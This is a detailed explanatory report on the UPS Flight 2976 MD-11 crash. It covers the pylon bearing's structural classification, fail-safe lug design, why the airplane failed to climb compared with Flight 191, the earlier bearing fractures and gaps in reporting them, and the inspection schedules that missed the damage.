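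A part that needs this treatment is called a principal structural element, or PSE. It carries a significant share of the loads in flight or on the ground, and its failure could be catastrophic. Rohr, which supplied the MD-11's pylons, did the analysis during the airplane's development. Aviation Week reported that Rohr classed the lugs, but not the spherical bearings, as PSEs. Rohr's business is now part of Collins Aerospace, which probably explains why Collins joined the investigation.

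The rule behind this analysis is 14 CFR 25.571, in the part of the regulations that covers large airplanes. Two trade publications mistakenly place it in Part 29, which covers large helicopters. Aviation Week gives the number as 29.751. *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, an AVweb guest post by Teresa Konopka, a safety engineer who used to work at Boeing, cites 29.571, the equivalent rule for helicopters.

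Konopka also wrote that the MD-11's pylon lugs were secondary structure. But Boeing testified that the lugs were principal structural elements (PSEs) and the bearing was not, according to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*. Boeing's account is better supported, because in 2014 it asked the FAA to extend the inspection limits for 104 MD-11 PSEs, including the lugs.

The lugs had their own crack analysis and special inspections, but because of this classification, the bearing inside them did not need either. Neither Boeing's planning document nor UPS's maintenance program required the race to be replaced at a set age. David Springer, UPS's senior director of engineering, told the hearing that it "would have flown to failure", as Rosenblatt reported.

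Someone who looked only at the moment of failure could reasonably conclude that the bearing's race was not critical. A broken lug can let the pylon come off, but when a race breaks, its pieces remain trapped between the ball and the lugs, and the engine stays in place. According to Flying, neither Boeing nor the FAA knew of the potential problem with the bearing when the MD-11 was certified in 1990.

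Boeing described the lugs as "fail-safe", meaning that if one failed, the other could support the load. Designers often build a part from two pieces instead of one thick one for this reason. A crack that runs all the way through one piece does not continue into the piece beside it.

For such a design to work over many years, somebody also has to notice the first failure. The FAA believed this would be easy. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser on the safety of aircraft in service, said the failure of one lug would be "very visible and very obvious", according to NTD. The surviving lug would only have to hold until mechanics found the broken one.

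### Why the second lug did not save the airplane

The backup depended on the two lugs failing independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each lug has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cracking through in a given period. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. But the lugs share a race. If the race also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of splitting, and one split in ten cracks through both lugs, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times higher, even though the lugs themselves are no weaker.

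That is roughly what happened on N259UP. The two lugs were separate pieces of metal, but they held the same bearing. When the bearing's race split, both lugs came under loads they were not meant to carry. By the time one lug broke, the other also had fatigue cracks.

When the first lug breaks, the second has to take over its share of the load in a fraction of a second, and a sudden load stresses metal more than the same load applied slowly. A sound lug might survive that, but a cracked one at the peak of the takeoff load was much less likely to. Flying reported that the two lugs failed simultaneously, so a mechanic could not have found one broken and the other still holding.

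Uneven loading would also have made any estimate of crack growth rates unreliable. In many structural metals, the growth rate rises with roughly the third or fourth power of the change in stress during each cycle. If one lug's share of the load went from a half to three-quarters, its stress would be 1.5 times as high, and a crack of the same size would grow about three to five times as fast. Bending would speed growth further. A calculation that assumed an intact bearing could therefore be badly wrong for a joint with a split race.

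Boeing later judged a bearing failure on another MD-11 not to be a safety issue, relying on a crack analysis of the lugs that showed "practically no growth". Aviation Week's account does not make clear what the analysis assumed about the bearing. The fatigue cracks on N259UP show that lugs in this joint could crack badly enough for the engine to come off.

### What Boeing and the FAA conceded

Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk. They had not realised that a failed bearing could lead to broken lugs, according to *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026). Violette said that events had not unfolded as the FAA had expected.

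According to AVweb, an FAA witness said that the bearing "should be considered a PSE". The witness said that a failed bearing does not directly make the lugs fail, but appears able to reduce their resistance to fatigue. This is a significant concession, because it accepts that a part can be critical if its failure damages nearby parts over time. Under the older reasoning, the bearing could safely be left out because its failure did not immediately release the engine.

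The witness's view does not by itself prove that Rohr broke the rules. Rohr made its decision during the airplane's development, before there was a record of broken races, and the FAA accepted the design. It is harder to judge whether Boeing and the FAA should have revisited the decision as that record grew, and the answer depends on what each knew about the earlier failures.

Boeing's witnesses also said that the pylon's designers had concentrated on landings with the wheels up or away from an airport, where a damaged pylon might spill fuel. No structural requirement existed to keep the pylon from separating, and the designers had not considered its complete separation from the wing, Flying reported. FAA testimony similarly indicated that current requirements assume a pylon may separate in certain emergency landings, and that they deal mainly with the fuel that might escape.

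The lugs were PSEs, so the manufacturer had to guard against their failure from fatigue, although Boeing's statement, taken literally, could suggest that nobody had to make sure the engine stayed on. But the designers apparently did not have to work out what would happen if those precautions failed and a whole pylon left the wing in flight. They relied on the lugs to prevent that.

John DeLeeuw, an NTSB member and former airline pilot, was troubled by how loosely the witnesses used the term "fail-safe". He said it had taken an accident for people to start asking these questions, and that the term needed more data and detail to support it. For this joint, that would mean stating how much load one lug can carry, for how many flights, and in what condition. An undamaged lug could carry the load alone much more easily than either lug on N259UP, where both had already cracked around the same failed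 bearing.

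## Why did the airplane fail to climb on its two remaining engines?

A three-engine airliner must be able to continue a takeoff if one engine fails after V1. Flight 2976 still had two running engines when it left the ground, but it never rose above about 30 feet. The NTSB has not yet explained why. In its January 2026 update, the agency said it would conduct a performance study to determine why the airplane gained so little height after losing the engine and pylon, and how the loss affected its handling. As far as public sources show, the NTSB had not released that study by early December 2026.

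Without the study, nobody outside the investigation can say how much thrust, lift or drag the airplane had. But the flight data, the hearing testimony and an earlier accident rule out some explanations and make others more likely.

### How much climb the rules require

FAA rules require a manufacturer to show that its airplane can lose an engine near V1 and still reach 35 feet within the published takeoff distance, but Flight 2976 climbed no higher than 29 feet.

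Under 14 CFR 25.121, a three-engine airplane flying on two engines with its wheels down must be able to climb at a gradient of only 0.3 percent, or 3 feet up for every 1,000 feet forward. Once the wheels are up, the minimum rises to 2.7 percent. Flight 2976 covered roughly 5,000 feet between the loss of the left-engine data and the first crashing sounds. Over that distance, a 0.3 percent gradient would add 15 feet and a 2.7 percent gradient about 135 feet. The airplane's left main landing gear hit the warehouse roof, so the wheels were evidently still down.

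A gradient of 0.3 percent also takes very little spare thrust. An MD-11F can weigh up to about 630,000 pounds at takeoff, and 0.3 percent of that is about 1,900 pounds, or about 3 percent of one engine's takeoff thrust. An airplane that only just met the rule would lose its ability to climb if drag rose by that amount or if a second engine weakened slightly. Flight 2976 may have had considerably more spare thrust, because the rule sets a minimum and the day was cool. It was also flying very close to the ground, where a wing produces less drag, but it still could not climb.

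### Losing an engine is different from losing its thrust

After an ordinary engine failure, the dead engine stays on the wing, and pilots fly at V2, a speed engineers calculate in advance, or slightly faster. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a study of the 1979 Chicago accident, points out that V2 assumes the loss of one engine's thrust and nothing else. The calculation assumes that the wing produces as much lift as before and still carries the engine's weight.

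Losing the whole engine has some helpful effects. It removes the drag that a dead engine would create as air forced its fan to turn, and it makes the airplane more than four tons lighter.

The harm comes from the engine tearing away, which can rip the wing's skin or leading edge, leave broken structure sticking into the airflow, cut hydraulic and electrical lines, and open a fuel line. The fire on Flight 2976's left wing had only about twenty seconds to weaken a large structure, so torn metal and leaking fuel are more likely to have affected the flight than burned-through structure.

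Losing the left engine also unbalances the airplane. The right engine's thrust swings the nose to the left, and any loss of lift on the left wing lowers that wing, though the missing weight of the engine tends to raise it. Pilots counter these forces with the rudder, the ailerons and the spoilers (panels on top of each wing that reduce its lift). All of these add drag, so an airplane may use up its spare thrust just staying level. That is presumably why the NTSB is studying the handling and the climb together.

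### The right engine and the tail engine

Soon after the left engine's readings failed, the throttle levers for the tail and right engines moved forward. Airliners often take off with less than full thrust to reduce engine wear, so pilots may be able to add more. The recorded lever angles show how much thrust the pilots commanded, but the engines' rotor speeds are a better guide to how much thrust the engines produced.

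A jet engine of this type has two sets of rotating parts, called rotors. The low-speed rotor, whose speed is called N1, includes the large front fan that produces most of the thrust. The high-speed rotor, whose speed is called N2, is in the core. On the right engine, both speeds increased after the levers moved and then held steady until about three seconds before the data ended. By then the airplane was breaking up against buildings, so the crash almost certainly caused the change at the end.

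The NTSB reported "minor perturbations" in the tail engine's N1 and N2 but did not say how large they were or how long they lasted. It also did not say whether the tail engine sped up as the right engine had. If it did not, it was giving less thrust than the pilots had asked for, even if it had not failed outright.

Within days of the crash, people studying the videos had suggested that the tail engine was damaged. The Wikipedia article *UPS Airlines Flight 2976*, in a copy from March 2026, describes bursts of flame from its exhaust. It says aviation experts suggested that the engine sucked in debris from the left engine and suffered a compressor stall, but that the NTSB had not confirmed this. In a compressor stall, the smooth airflow through the engine breaks down. The engine may bang, shoot out flames and lose thrust, then recover or stall again.

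The idea is physically reasonable. The tail engine's intake is above the rear fuselage, and the left engine passed over that part of the airplane while on fire. A compressor can also stall without taking in anything solid, because hot gas or very disturbed air at the intake may be enough. Small, brief changes in rotor speed would fit any of these causes.

If the tail engine had failed completely, both of its speeds would have fallen sharply. That did not happen, so the engine was still running and probably still producing a good deal of thrust.

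The NTSB sent two of the fan-blade fragments from the runway to its laboratory. Its preliminary report does not say which engine they came from, but lists them alongside parts of the left engine, the most likely source because it broke up on the runway. If they came from the tail engine, they would be direct evidence that something had hit its fan. Neither the preliminary report nor the January update gives the laboratory's findings.

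In January, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026) noted that neither of the other engines had been on fire, and that some experts had earlier suspected debris damage to the tail engine. The lack of fire does not rule out that damage, although news coverage that month seemed to suggest it did. An engine's fire detectors sense heat around the outside of its core, while the flames from a compressor stall come out through the exhaust. A stalling engine can therefore shoot flames while its fire signal stays at "no fire".

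The published evidence shows that the tail engine was disturbed in some way, and a loss of thrust is plausible. Debris is one possible cause. The performance study is needed to calculate whether such a loss would have been enough to stop the climb.

### Flight 191 lost the same engine and climbed

American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, also lost its left engine and pylon, at Chicago in 1979. Boeing officials testified in May 2026 that the pylons of the DC-10 and the MD-11 were "very similar", according to WDRB. But Flight 191 climbed to about 325 feet, then crashed because one wing lost lift.

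American had devised its forklift method to save time when carrying out two McDonnell Douglas bulletins, one of which called for new spherical bearings in the aft mounts. The damage happened as mechanics put the engine and pylon back. They installed the front bolt first, which left the whole assembly free to pivot, and the aft mount struck the wing clevis and cracked.

According to the FAA, Continental Airlines had caused nearly identical damage twice in the preceding six months and repaired it without telling McDonnell Douglas or the FAA. After the accident, inspectors found cracked mounts on nine more DC-10s, and the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate for 37 days.

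Losing the engine did not by itself bring down the airplane, but the separation also cut four hydraulic lines. Pressure in those lines had been holding out the slats on the outer part of the left wing. Slats are panels that slide forward from the leading edge for takeoff and landing so that the wing can fly more slowly without stalling. A wing stalls when air stops following its upper surface and much of the lift disappears. Without hydraulic pressure, the oncoming air pushed the left outer slats back in, which raised the left wing's stall speed above the right wing's.

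The pilots had no way of knowing this because they could not see the wings from the cockpit, and the loss of the left engine's generator had cut power to the captain's instruments, the stall warning and the slat disagreement warning. They followed the airline's procedure for an engine failure, which was to climb at V2. Nine seconds after liftoff the airplane was at 140 feet and 172 knots. It then slowed by about a knot per second, and at 159 knots the left wing stalled. Eleven seconds later the airplane hit the ground while rolled 112 degrees to the left.

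The NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc., DC-10, N110AA* gives the probable cause as this one-sided stall and the loss of the warnings, both resulting from the maintenance damage. The agency listed the airline's procedures among the contributing factors because they did not account for such an emergency. American later told its pilots to hold their speed if it was between V2 and V2 plus 10 knots, and not to slow below V2 plus 10 if they were faster.

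| | Flight 191 | Flight 2976 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the aft-mount damage | Maintenance with a forklift | Fatigue in the bearing race and lugs |
| Engine separation | About one second before liftoff | During rotation, close to liftoff |
| Left outer slats | Retracted | Stayed extended, by Boeing's account |
| Speed after separation | Rose to 172 knots, then fell to 159 | Groundspeed steady at about 184 knots |
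| Greatest height | About 325 feet | About 30 feet |
| Time from liftoff to impact | 31 seconds | About 22 seconds |

Flights 191 and 2976 lost their engines in similar ways, and both crews were already past V1 and V2, but the flights ended differently. Flight 191 rolled past vertical because one wing had stalled. According to one witness, Flight 2976 was already sinking before it rolled slightly. The Wikipedia article places the steep roll later, after the left wing had struck the fuel tanks.

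Flight 191's lesson about speed does not apply to Flight 2976 either. The Flight 191 crew had both height and speed, and they would have been safer keeping their speed. Instead they slowed from 172 to 159 knots, which provides enough energy to climb about 190 feet and accounts for nearly all of the DC-10's climb from 140 to 325 feet. The crew of Flight 2976 kept their speed but still did not climb, and they had no height they could give up to gain more speed.

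Flight 191 climbed and accelerated at the same time for its first nine seconds, even though the large McDonnell Douglas jet had lost its left engine, its left pylon and a piece of its wing. In simulator tests, the NTSB found that neither the loss of the engine nor the retraction of the slats would by itself have made a qualified crew lose control, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*. Losing an engine and pylon therefore does not always prevent a climb. Flight 2976 probably had another problem, such as weaker thrust from the tail engine, worse damage to the left wing, or more drag. Weight could also explain part of the difference, since Flight 2976 was carrying fuel for Honolulu and Flight 191 was only going to Los Angeles.

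UPS took a firmer view in its submission to the NTSB, writing that "once the pylon separated from the aircraft, the crash was inevitable", as Funk reported. UPS trained the pilots and has an interest in showing that they could have done nothing, but it may well be right about this flight, because the crew could no longer stop and had about 20 seconds to act. If applied to all airplanes that lose a pylon, the claim conflicts with what the NTSB found about Flight 191.

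### Did the slats stay out?

After the 1979 accident, the slats were the first thing to check. Boeing said at the May hearing that they had stayed extended on Flight 2976 after the engine tore loose, according to Z93 Country. The broadcast report does not explain how Boeing knew this. But the airplane's behaviour is consistent with Boeing's statement, because slats closing on one side should have caused an early and increasing roll.

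McDonnell Douglas had changed the hydraulics after Flight 191 to prevent a repeat. *DC10 slats*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, explains how the fix works on the DC-10. Normally, hydraulic fluid trapped between a control valve and the slats' actuators holds the slats out. On Flight 191, the broken lines let that fluid escape. The left and right slat mechanisms now have balanced relief valves, which close when the pressure drops and trap the remaining fluid, locking the slats in place. The FAA describes the system as needing hydraulic pressure to move the slats in either direction.

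The later MD-11 very probably has the same device, because the NTSB's hearing agenda lists an abbreviation for "slat balanced relief valve". A forum post alone would be weak evidence of this.

The flaps, which extend from the back of the wing, are protected differently. Two separate hydraulic systems power each section of flap on an MD-11, according to *Supporting technical information A98H0003*, which Canada's Transportation Safety Board published in an earlier MD-11 investigation. Losing the hydraulic system nearest the left engine should therefore have left the flaps with hydraulic power.

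Working slats and flaps would rule out the main cause of the Chicago crash as an explanation for this one. The left wing could still have produced less lift than normal if the pylon tore away part of its leading edge, as happened in 1979. The NTSB has not said in either of its reports on Flight 2976 whether it did.

### Other systems near the pylon

Fuel, hydraulic and electrical lines, fire detectors and parts of the slat system run through or near an MD-11's pylon. The NTSB devoted a session to these systems on the second day of the hearing. Boeing's witnesses described how the hydraulic systems back each other up and how designers routed the wiring to the fire shutoff valve, according to AVweb.

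They had placed that wiring out of the path of an uncontained rotor burst, in which a spinning disk breaks apart and throws pieces through the engine's casing. In 1989, a burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 disabled all three hydraulic systems, and the airplane crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. But wiring placed to avoid flying fragments may still be vulnerable when a whole pylon pulls away from the wing. The published accounts do not say whether the shutoff valve worked on Flight 2976, or whether a failed valve fed the fire.

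Both recorders kept running until the crash, so the airplane did not lose all electrical power. It is not clear from the coverage of the hearing whether any of the pilots' instruments failed, or which ones.

### Why the rules did not cover this emergency

McDonnell Douglas did not have to show that an MD-11 could climb after losing an entire engine and pylon. The rules treat the loss of a pylon mainly as a fuel-spill hazard in emergency landings. The FAA explains that some manufacturers design engine mounts to break under very high loads on the ground, but they do not intend an engine to come off in flight.

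That approach is defensible if separations in flight are extremely rare. A separating engine can go in many directions and damage almost anything near its path, so engineers would struggle to choose one case to test, and it may be safer to focus on designing a mount that does not fail.

The 1979 Chicago crash showed that an engine tearing loose could damage other parts of the airplane, eleven years before the FAA certified the MD-11. In December 1991, a China Airlines 747 freighter lost an engine after takeoff from Taipei, and the engine knocked off the one beside it. The same thing happened to an El Al 747 near Amsterdam in October 1992. Both crews lost control of roll, and the airplanes crashed. These two accidents came after the MD-11 was certified, but regulators had decades to consider them.

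After Flight 191, the NTSB recommended that certification account for multiple failures caused by damage to a structure with essential systems running through it. A pylon is such a structure. At the May hearing, the NTSB said the FAA had declined to follow recommendations from that period and asked why. The FAA replied that it was "not aware we had that position", according to WDRB, which does not identify the recommendations.

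## What was known about earlier failures of the same bearing?

NTSB investigators found records of ten bearing races that had broken in service on MD-11s before the one in N259UP's left pylon. The first fracture was from July 2002 and the last from December 2022. In at least three cases, the lugs around the broken race had also bent, cracked or spread apart. Boeing learned of seven of the fractures and airlines reported four to the FAA, but neither Boeing nor the FAA concluded that a broken race could lead to the loss of an engine.

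### An earlier warning about the DC-10

Bearings in this position cracked on the DC-10 years before McDonnell Douglas built the MD-11. In *DC-10 Service Bulletin 54-48* (1975, reissued February 1980), the company told airlines that seven operators had found eleven cracked bearings in the aft mounts of DC-10 wing pylons. The airplanes had flown between 1,500 and 8,000 hours. The company warned that continued flight with a cracked bearing could cause "additional damage to the wing/pylon aft attach structure".

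The replacement bearing had a thicker hub and a ball of more ductile metal, which suggests the DC-10 balls had been cracking. On the MD-11, the ring around the ball cracked instead. But McDonnell Douglas clearly expected a bad bearing might damage the parts around it. Mechanics who found damage in the bulkhead were to enlarge the hole and fit an oversize bearing, which came in four sizes.

McDonnell Douglas only recommended the change and let each airline choose a convenient time for it. The company estimated that the work would take 130 hours of labour per airplane, not counting the removal of the engines. Mechanics would spend only two of those hours on the bearings themselves and the rest getting to them and closing up afterwards.

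Jeff Guzzetti, a former federal crash investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in January 2026 that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin had called failures of the race a "safety of flight condition", and that he was surprised Boeing had not used those words in 2011. The phrase does not appear in Bulletin 54-48, so he may have been thinking of another document. But McDonnell Douglas had described the risk to the surrounding structure in writing more than 25 years before Boeing reviewed the MD-11 fractures.

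### The ten fractures

No published account describes all ten cases in full. The table combines details from Aviation Week with dates and cycle counts from Konopka's guest post for AVweb. The 2017 entry is the least certain, because Konopka mentions only a deformed lug and does not say that the race had broken.

| Date | Operator | Flight cycles | Damage to the lugs | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
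| July 2002 | Not named | 8,515 | Forward lug bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches | Boeing |
| August 2007 | FedEx | 8,663 | None mentioned | The FAA; Boeing approved a new bearing, apparently unaware that the old one had broken |
| September 2007 | Not named | 6,058 | One lug cracked | Boeing, which told the FAA about the broken race |
| October 2008 to February 2009 (three fractures) | UPS in one case | 11,172 in October; 13,650 in February | Gap of 0.027 inches in one case | Boeing |
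| 2017 | Not named | Not published | Lug deformed | Boeing |
| From June 2020 (two fractures) | FedEx | Not published | Not published | Boeing, the FAA or both |
| December 2022 | FedEx | Not published | Not published | Neither |

In the 2002 case, the race had broken in half. Boeing told the operator to replace the bearing immediately and the whole aft bulkhead at the next heavy maintenance visit. Its engineers evidently did not trust the bent lug to last. Yet investigators found no sign that Boeing considered what the damage might mean for other MD-11s. Broderick wrote in *Analysis, Reporting Mistakes Masked MD-11 Failure Risk, NTSB Probe Reveals* that this first misjudgment hindered the FAA's safety evaluation and may have created the conditions for the accident.

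Five of the fractures were found in the 18 months from August 2007. All the airplanes with published cycle counts had flown far fewer cycles than N259UP, which had flown 21,043. Each published count is an upper limit on how long the race lasted, because it gives the airplane's total cycles when the damage was found. The race may have broken well before then, or it may have been a replacement.

FedEx had at least four of the ten cases, but its airplanes may have been no worse than other airlines', because FedEx seems to have inspected them more often. According to FreightWaves' *FedEx's MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami*, the airline had done some work and inspection on the pylons since 2008 at every "C check", a heavy maintenance visit about every two years. Where FedEx saw early signs of wear, it replaced the bearing, and in one case the lug. The ten cases are therefore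 only the fractures that someone found and recorded. After the crash, UPS looked for displaced races and found them on three more of its own MD-11s.

### Who told whom

Boeing knew of seven of the ten fractures and the FAA knew of four, including two that were reported to both. Neither heard about the remaining one, on a FedEx airplane in December 2022.

The FAA received service difficulty reports, which airlines file when they find certain faults, for four of the ten failures. Boeing also told the FAA about the September 2007 fracture through a separate channel, so the agency may have known of slightly more than four. NTSB member Tom Chapman said operators should have reported all ten, according to Carrier Management (2026). Brian Knaup, who manages the FAA branch for the safety of aircraft in service, could not explain why the other six had no such report.

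In the first FedEx case, in August 2007, FedEx reported the fractured race to the FAA. Boeing approved the bearing's replacement as a major repair, but investigators found no evidence that Boeing knew why FedEx needed a new one. A month later Boeing received another operator's broken race, and its engineers apparently did not realise it was the second in two months.

### Why the published totals differ

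When the NTSB published its update in January 2026, the only public count of earlier failures was the one in Boeing's 2011 letter to operators, which described four failures on three airplanes. These were most likely the September 2007 fracture and the three from 2008 and 2009, with two of the broken races on one airplane.

At the May hearing, NTSB staff cited a total of nine operator reports covering ten instances, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports*. One report must have covered two fractures, possibly because a single airplane had two broken races. That would also explain why Konopka lists only five dated cases up to February 2009, while the table has six fractures.

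Sources disagree about what a total of seven covers. Funk reported that Boeing had received reports of seven flaws before it asked the FAA to extend the inspection limits for the lugs, and that three more followed. Aviation Week gives seven as the total ever reported to Boeing. If seven fractures preceded the request, Aviation Week's and Konopka's accounts both omit one. It seems more likely that Boeing's overall total was mistaken for the number before the request. On either count, Boeing had heard of at least five when it applied for the extension in 2014.

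The ten cases occurred between 2002 and 2022, according to STAT Times' *NTSB hearing reveals prior warnings before fatal UPS MD-11 crash* (2026). Carrier Management and NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026) both place them within the previous 15 years, which cannot be right because it would exclude every case before 2011.

### How Boeing reviewed the 2007 case

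Boeing sorts reports of problems with aircraft in service through its continued operational safety (COS) process. It sends any problem that may affect safety to an internal safety review board and reports it to the FAA. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying an aircraft type. Boeing and the FAA signed a formal agreement on this process in 2005.

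Only two of the nine operator reports went through a formal COS review. The first, from September 2007, concerned a broken race and a cracked lug that a maintenance company had found on an MD-11 with 6,058 cycles. Mechanics can sometimes grind out a small crack, but Boeing judged this one too large and recommended a new bulkhead.

The safety review board then decided that the fracture was "not a safety issue". Boeing told the FAA that "this bearing failure will not cause the lug joint failure", and gave three reasons:

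- An analysis of cracks in the lugs had shown "practically no growth".
- If one lug did fail, the other would hold.
- Mechanics would notice the damage. A general visual inspection and a detailed one were each due every 60 months on alternating schedules, so somebody would look at the mount every 30 months.

The cracked lug was direct evidence against the first reason, the calculation that cracks hardly grow. Its crack was too large to grind out, and the airplane had less than a third of the cycles N259UP had at the time of the accident. It also weakened the second reason, because the crack had appeared beside a broken race, and both lugs shared that race. The third reason depended on the damage being visible from outside and on operators keeping to those intervals.

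Melanie Violette, the FAA's technical adviser, told the hearing that information about the crack never reached the COS process. If so, the review of the event went ahead without knowledge of the crack, while one part of Boeing was advising an operator to scrap a bulkhead because of it. Violette said the decision "might very well have been different" had the crack been known. STAT Times quotes her more firmly, as saying that knowledge of severe lug damage "would have changed the safety determination".

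Clifford Law Offices, which represents seven of the victims' families, gives a different account. Its press release, quoted in STAT Times, says that Boeing's review board concluded in 2007 that a failed bearing could damage the lugs, but that management still did not treat it as a safety issue. The firm is suing over the crash, so its summary needs to be read with care. The two accounts may still be compatible. The board relied on a crack analysis, which shows that it had at least considered a cracked lug in theory, and Violette's point was that nobody reported an actual one to those running the process.

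The second failure to get a COS review involved a UPS airplane. It was probably the fracture from October 2008, since Rosenblatt reported that Boeing analysed one report from 2007 and one from 2008. Boeing treated it as an extension of the 2007 case, which the agreement then in force allowed, so the FAA had one case covering two broken races. Under today's rules Boeing would open a separate case for each, and the repetition could lead the FAA to start its own review.

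Aviation Week describes no such review for the case with the 0.027-inch gap. Those lugs had no detectable cracks, but the gap meant that a race had pushed the lugs apart, as in 2002.

### What Boeing told operators

Boeing sent MD-11 operators a service letter in May 2008 and a revised version on February 7, 2011. Manufacturers normally use service letters for routine information, and service bulletins or alert service bulletins for notable or urgent safety problems. Airline engineers could therefore tell from the type of document that Boeing did not consider the matter urgent.

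The 2008 letter described only the fracture from September 2007 and left out the cracked lug. It said existing inspections were enough to detect a complete failure of the race.

By 2011 Boeing knew of at least three airplanes with damage to the lugs as well as the race, but the revised letter still did not mention lug damage. According to the NTSB, the letter described how the four races had split at the groove and slid out of the lugs. Boeing said it had reviewed the failure and found that it "would not result in a safety of flight condition". The letter also told operators that the maintenance manual now included a check for a race sticking out beyond the lugs.

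That left operators with ambiguous guidance on inspections. Chris Hentz, a vice president of ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, which maintained UPS's MD-11s, summarised it in a letter that Funk quoted in July. Boeing had said that the inspection intervals and requirements for the aft bulkhead were sufficient, but that changes to the requirements for the bearing were warranted so that mechanics would reliably detect a displaced race. Operators could keep the schedule and change what mechanics looked for, or they could take "sufficient" to mean that nothing had to change. UPS reviewed each version and left its maintenance program unchanged.

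The redesigned bearing eliminated the groove where the cracks had started. Sources disagree about when operators first heard of the new design. Aviation Week reports that the 2008 letter recommended it. But Chihoon Shin, the NTSB's lead investigator, told the hearing that the 2011 revision added the information about the redesigned bearing, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn't Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026). Rosenblatt also dates that information to the revision.

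Boeing recommended the new bearing, part number S00399-523, only as a replacement for one that an operator had found unserviceable. Operators did not have to remove sound bearings of the old type, S00399-1, and could replace a broken one with another of the same type. A cracked race that nobody had noticed could therefore stay in an airplane indefinitely. The bearing in N259UP appears to have been of the old type when the airplane crashed, almost 15 years after the revised letter.

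A service letter cannot ban a part, so the FAA would have had to issue an airworthiness directive to make airlines fit the new bearing. The FAA had little reason to do so while Boeing was telling it that the fractures were not a safety issue.

### Why the FAA saw no trend

The FAA also looks for patterns across many reports, but four reports of broken races in 14 years were too few for it to analyse as a trend. Knaup said that Boeing aircraft are involved in more than 20,000 service difficulty reports a year. About 100 of those concern smoke in the cockpit, which is enough for the FAA to analyse the trend. At those rates, the FAA would have received about 350 smoke reports for each one about the bearing.

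Boeing also sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year through the COS process. About half concern potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 of those lead to an airworthiness directive. A case in which Boeing had assured the FAA that the part was not a safety issue was one of thousands that needed the agency's attention.

Better reporting alone would not have been enough. If operators had reported all ten fractures, the FAA would have received about one report every two years, still far fewer than it received about smoke. Counting reports works well for faults that are common across a large fleet, but badly for a structural fault in a type with few airplanes left, where a handful of cases may be a large share of all that exist. Because this joint holds an engine on, a single report of a cracked lug beside a broken race should have carried more weight than any count.

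The service difficulty reports were also hard to find because, according to witnesses at the hearing, airlines used inconsistent part names and codes in them. A search under one name could miss another airline's report of the same failure. The database held only four reports, so a search that missed three would have made the fracture look like an isolated case.

Boeing might have noticed the overlap by comparing its own files with the FAA's. Before the crash, two fractures were on record only with the FAA, and Boeing had no regular way of learning about them. It did not routinely search the FAA database for trends because it was concerned about the quality of the data, according to Air Data News' *NTSB questions why earlier MD-11 pylon failures did not prevent fatal UPS* (2026). The company is now working with regulators on ways to improve this.

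### How Boeing, the FAA and UPS explain it

Boeing cannot fully explain its decisions because it no longer has complete records of the seven incidents it knew about. The missing records include its analysis of the first incident, from 2002. Scott Hirsch, a senior director of fleet operations at Boeing, was asked why the company had reported only some of the events behind the revised letter to the FAA. "I don't understand the decision protocol that they used," he said. He added that all the events would be reportable today.

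In its July submission to the NTSB, Boeing said it had reviewed a failed bearing in 2008 and found no safety concern on the information then available, according to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026). Boeing's knowledge of the cracked lug weakens this defence, since its own engineers had judged the crack too large to repair. If the review board did not see that information, the failure was internal to Boeing.

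The FAA admits that it misjudged the risk, but according to Violette, the agency relied on what Boeing told it, and the evidence supports her on that point. The published testimony doesn't show whether FAA staff asked if any lug had been damaged, which would have been a natural question because the conclusion depended on the strength of the lugs.

UPS also says it depended on Boeing. Springer, its engineering director, said the service letters made the problem "sound almost benign". Shannon Deckard, the airline's director of quality assurance, said UPS would have been more concerned if it had known about damage to the lugs. Boeing left the bent lug of 2002 and the cracked one of 2007 out of both letters, and UPS had no obvious way to learn about them. But UPS had more than the letters to go on, because a race had already broken on one of its own MD-11s by the time it reviewed the 2011 revision.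 The public accounts do not describe the condition of that airplane's lugs.

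## Why did scheduled inspections not find the damage?

Mechanics checked the left aft mount of N259UP by eye in October 2021 and greased its bearing 17 days before the crash. Neither job was likely to reveal a crack inside the joint. The inspection that could have found cracks in the lugs was not due until the airplane reached 29,200 cycles, about 8,000 more than it had flown. UPS had never required mechanics to look for a bearing race that had broken and moved, although Boeing had described that check in the maintenance manual.

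### The scheduled tasks on the aft mount

UPS's maintenance program had five tasks for this joint. The intervals and completion dates below come from the NTSB's preliminary report, and the last column follows from them.

| Task | Interval or limit | Last done on N259UP | Next due |
|---|---|---|---|
| General visual inspection | 72 months | October 28, 2021 | October 2027 |
| Detailed visual inspection | 72 months | October 28, 2021 | October 2027 |
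| Lubrication of thrust links and spherical bearings | 24 months or 4,800 hours | October 18, 2025 | October 2027 at the latest |
| Special detailed inspection of the wing clevis | 28,000 cycles | Never | After about 7,000 more cycles |
| Special detailed inspection of the lugs | 29,200 cycles | Never | After about 8,200 more cycles |

In a general visual inspection, a mechanic looks over an area from within reach, usually in ordinary light, for obvious damage such as a missing bolt, a leak or a bent part. In a detailed visual inspection, the mechanic examines one part or assembly with a strong light and, if needed, a mirror or magnifying glass. UPS mechanics did both with the pylon still on the wing, according to AVweb.

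A special detailed inspection uses instruments and may require taking much of the structure apart. One common method is eddy-current testing, in which a technician passes a small coil carrying alternating current over the metal to create currents in its surface. A crack disturbs those currents, so the instrument can detect even cracks too fine to see.

Every fatigue crack the NTSB described in this joint started out of sight, either inside the race or at the hole in a lug. The wing clevis blocks much of the rest of the joint from view. In the caption to a photograph of an intact joint on another airplane, the NTSB notes that the clevis hides the bearing.

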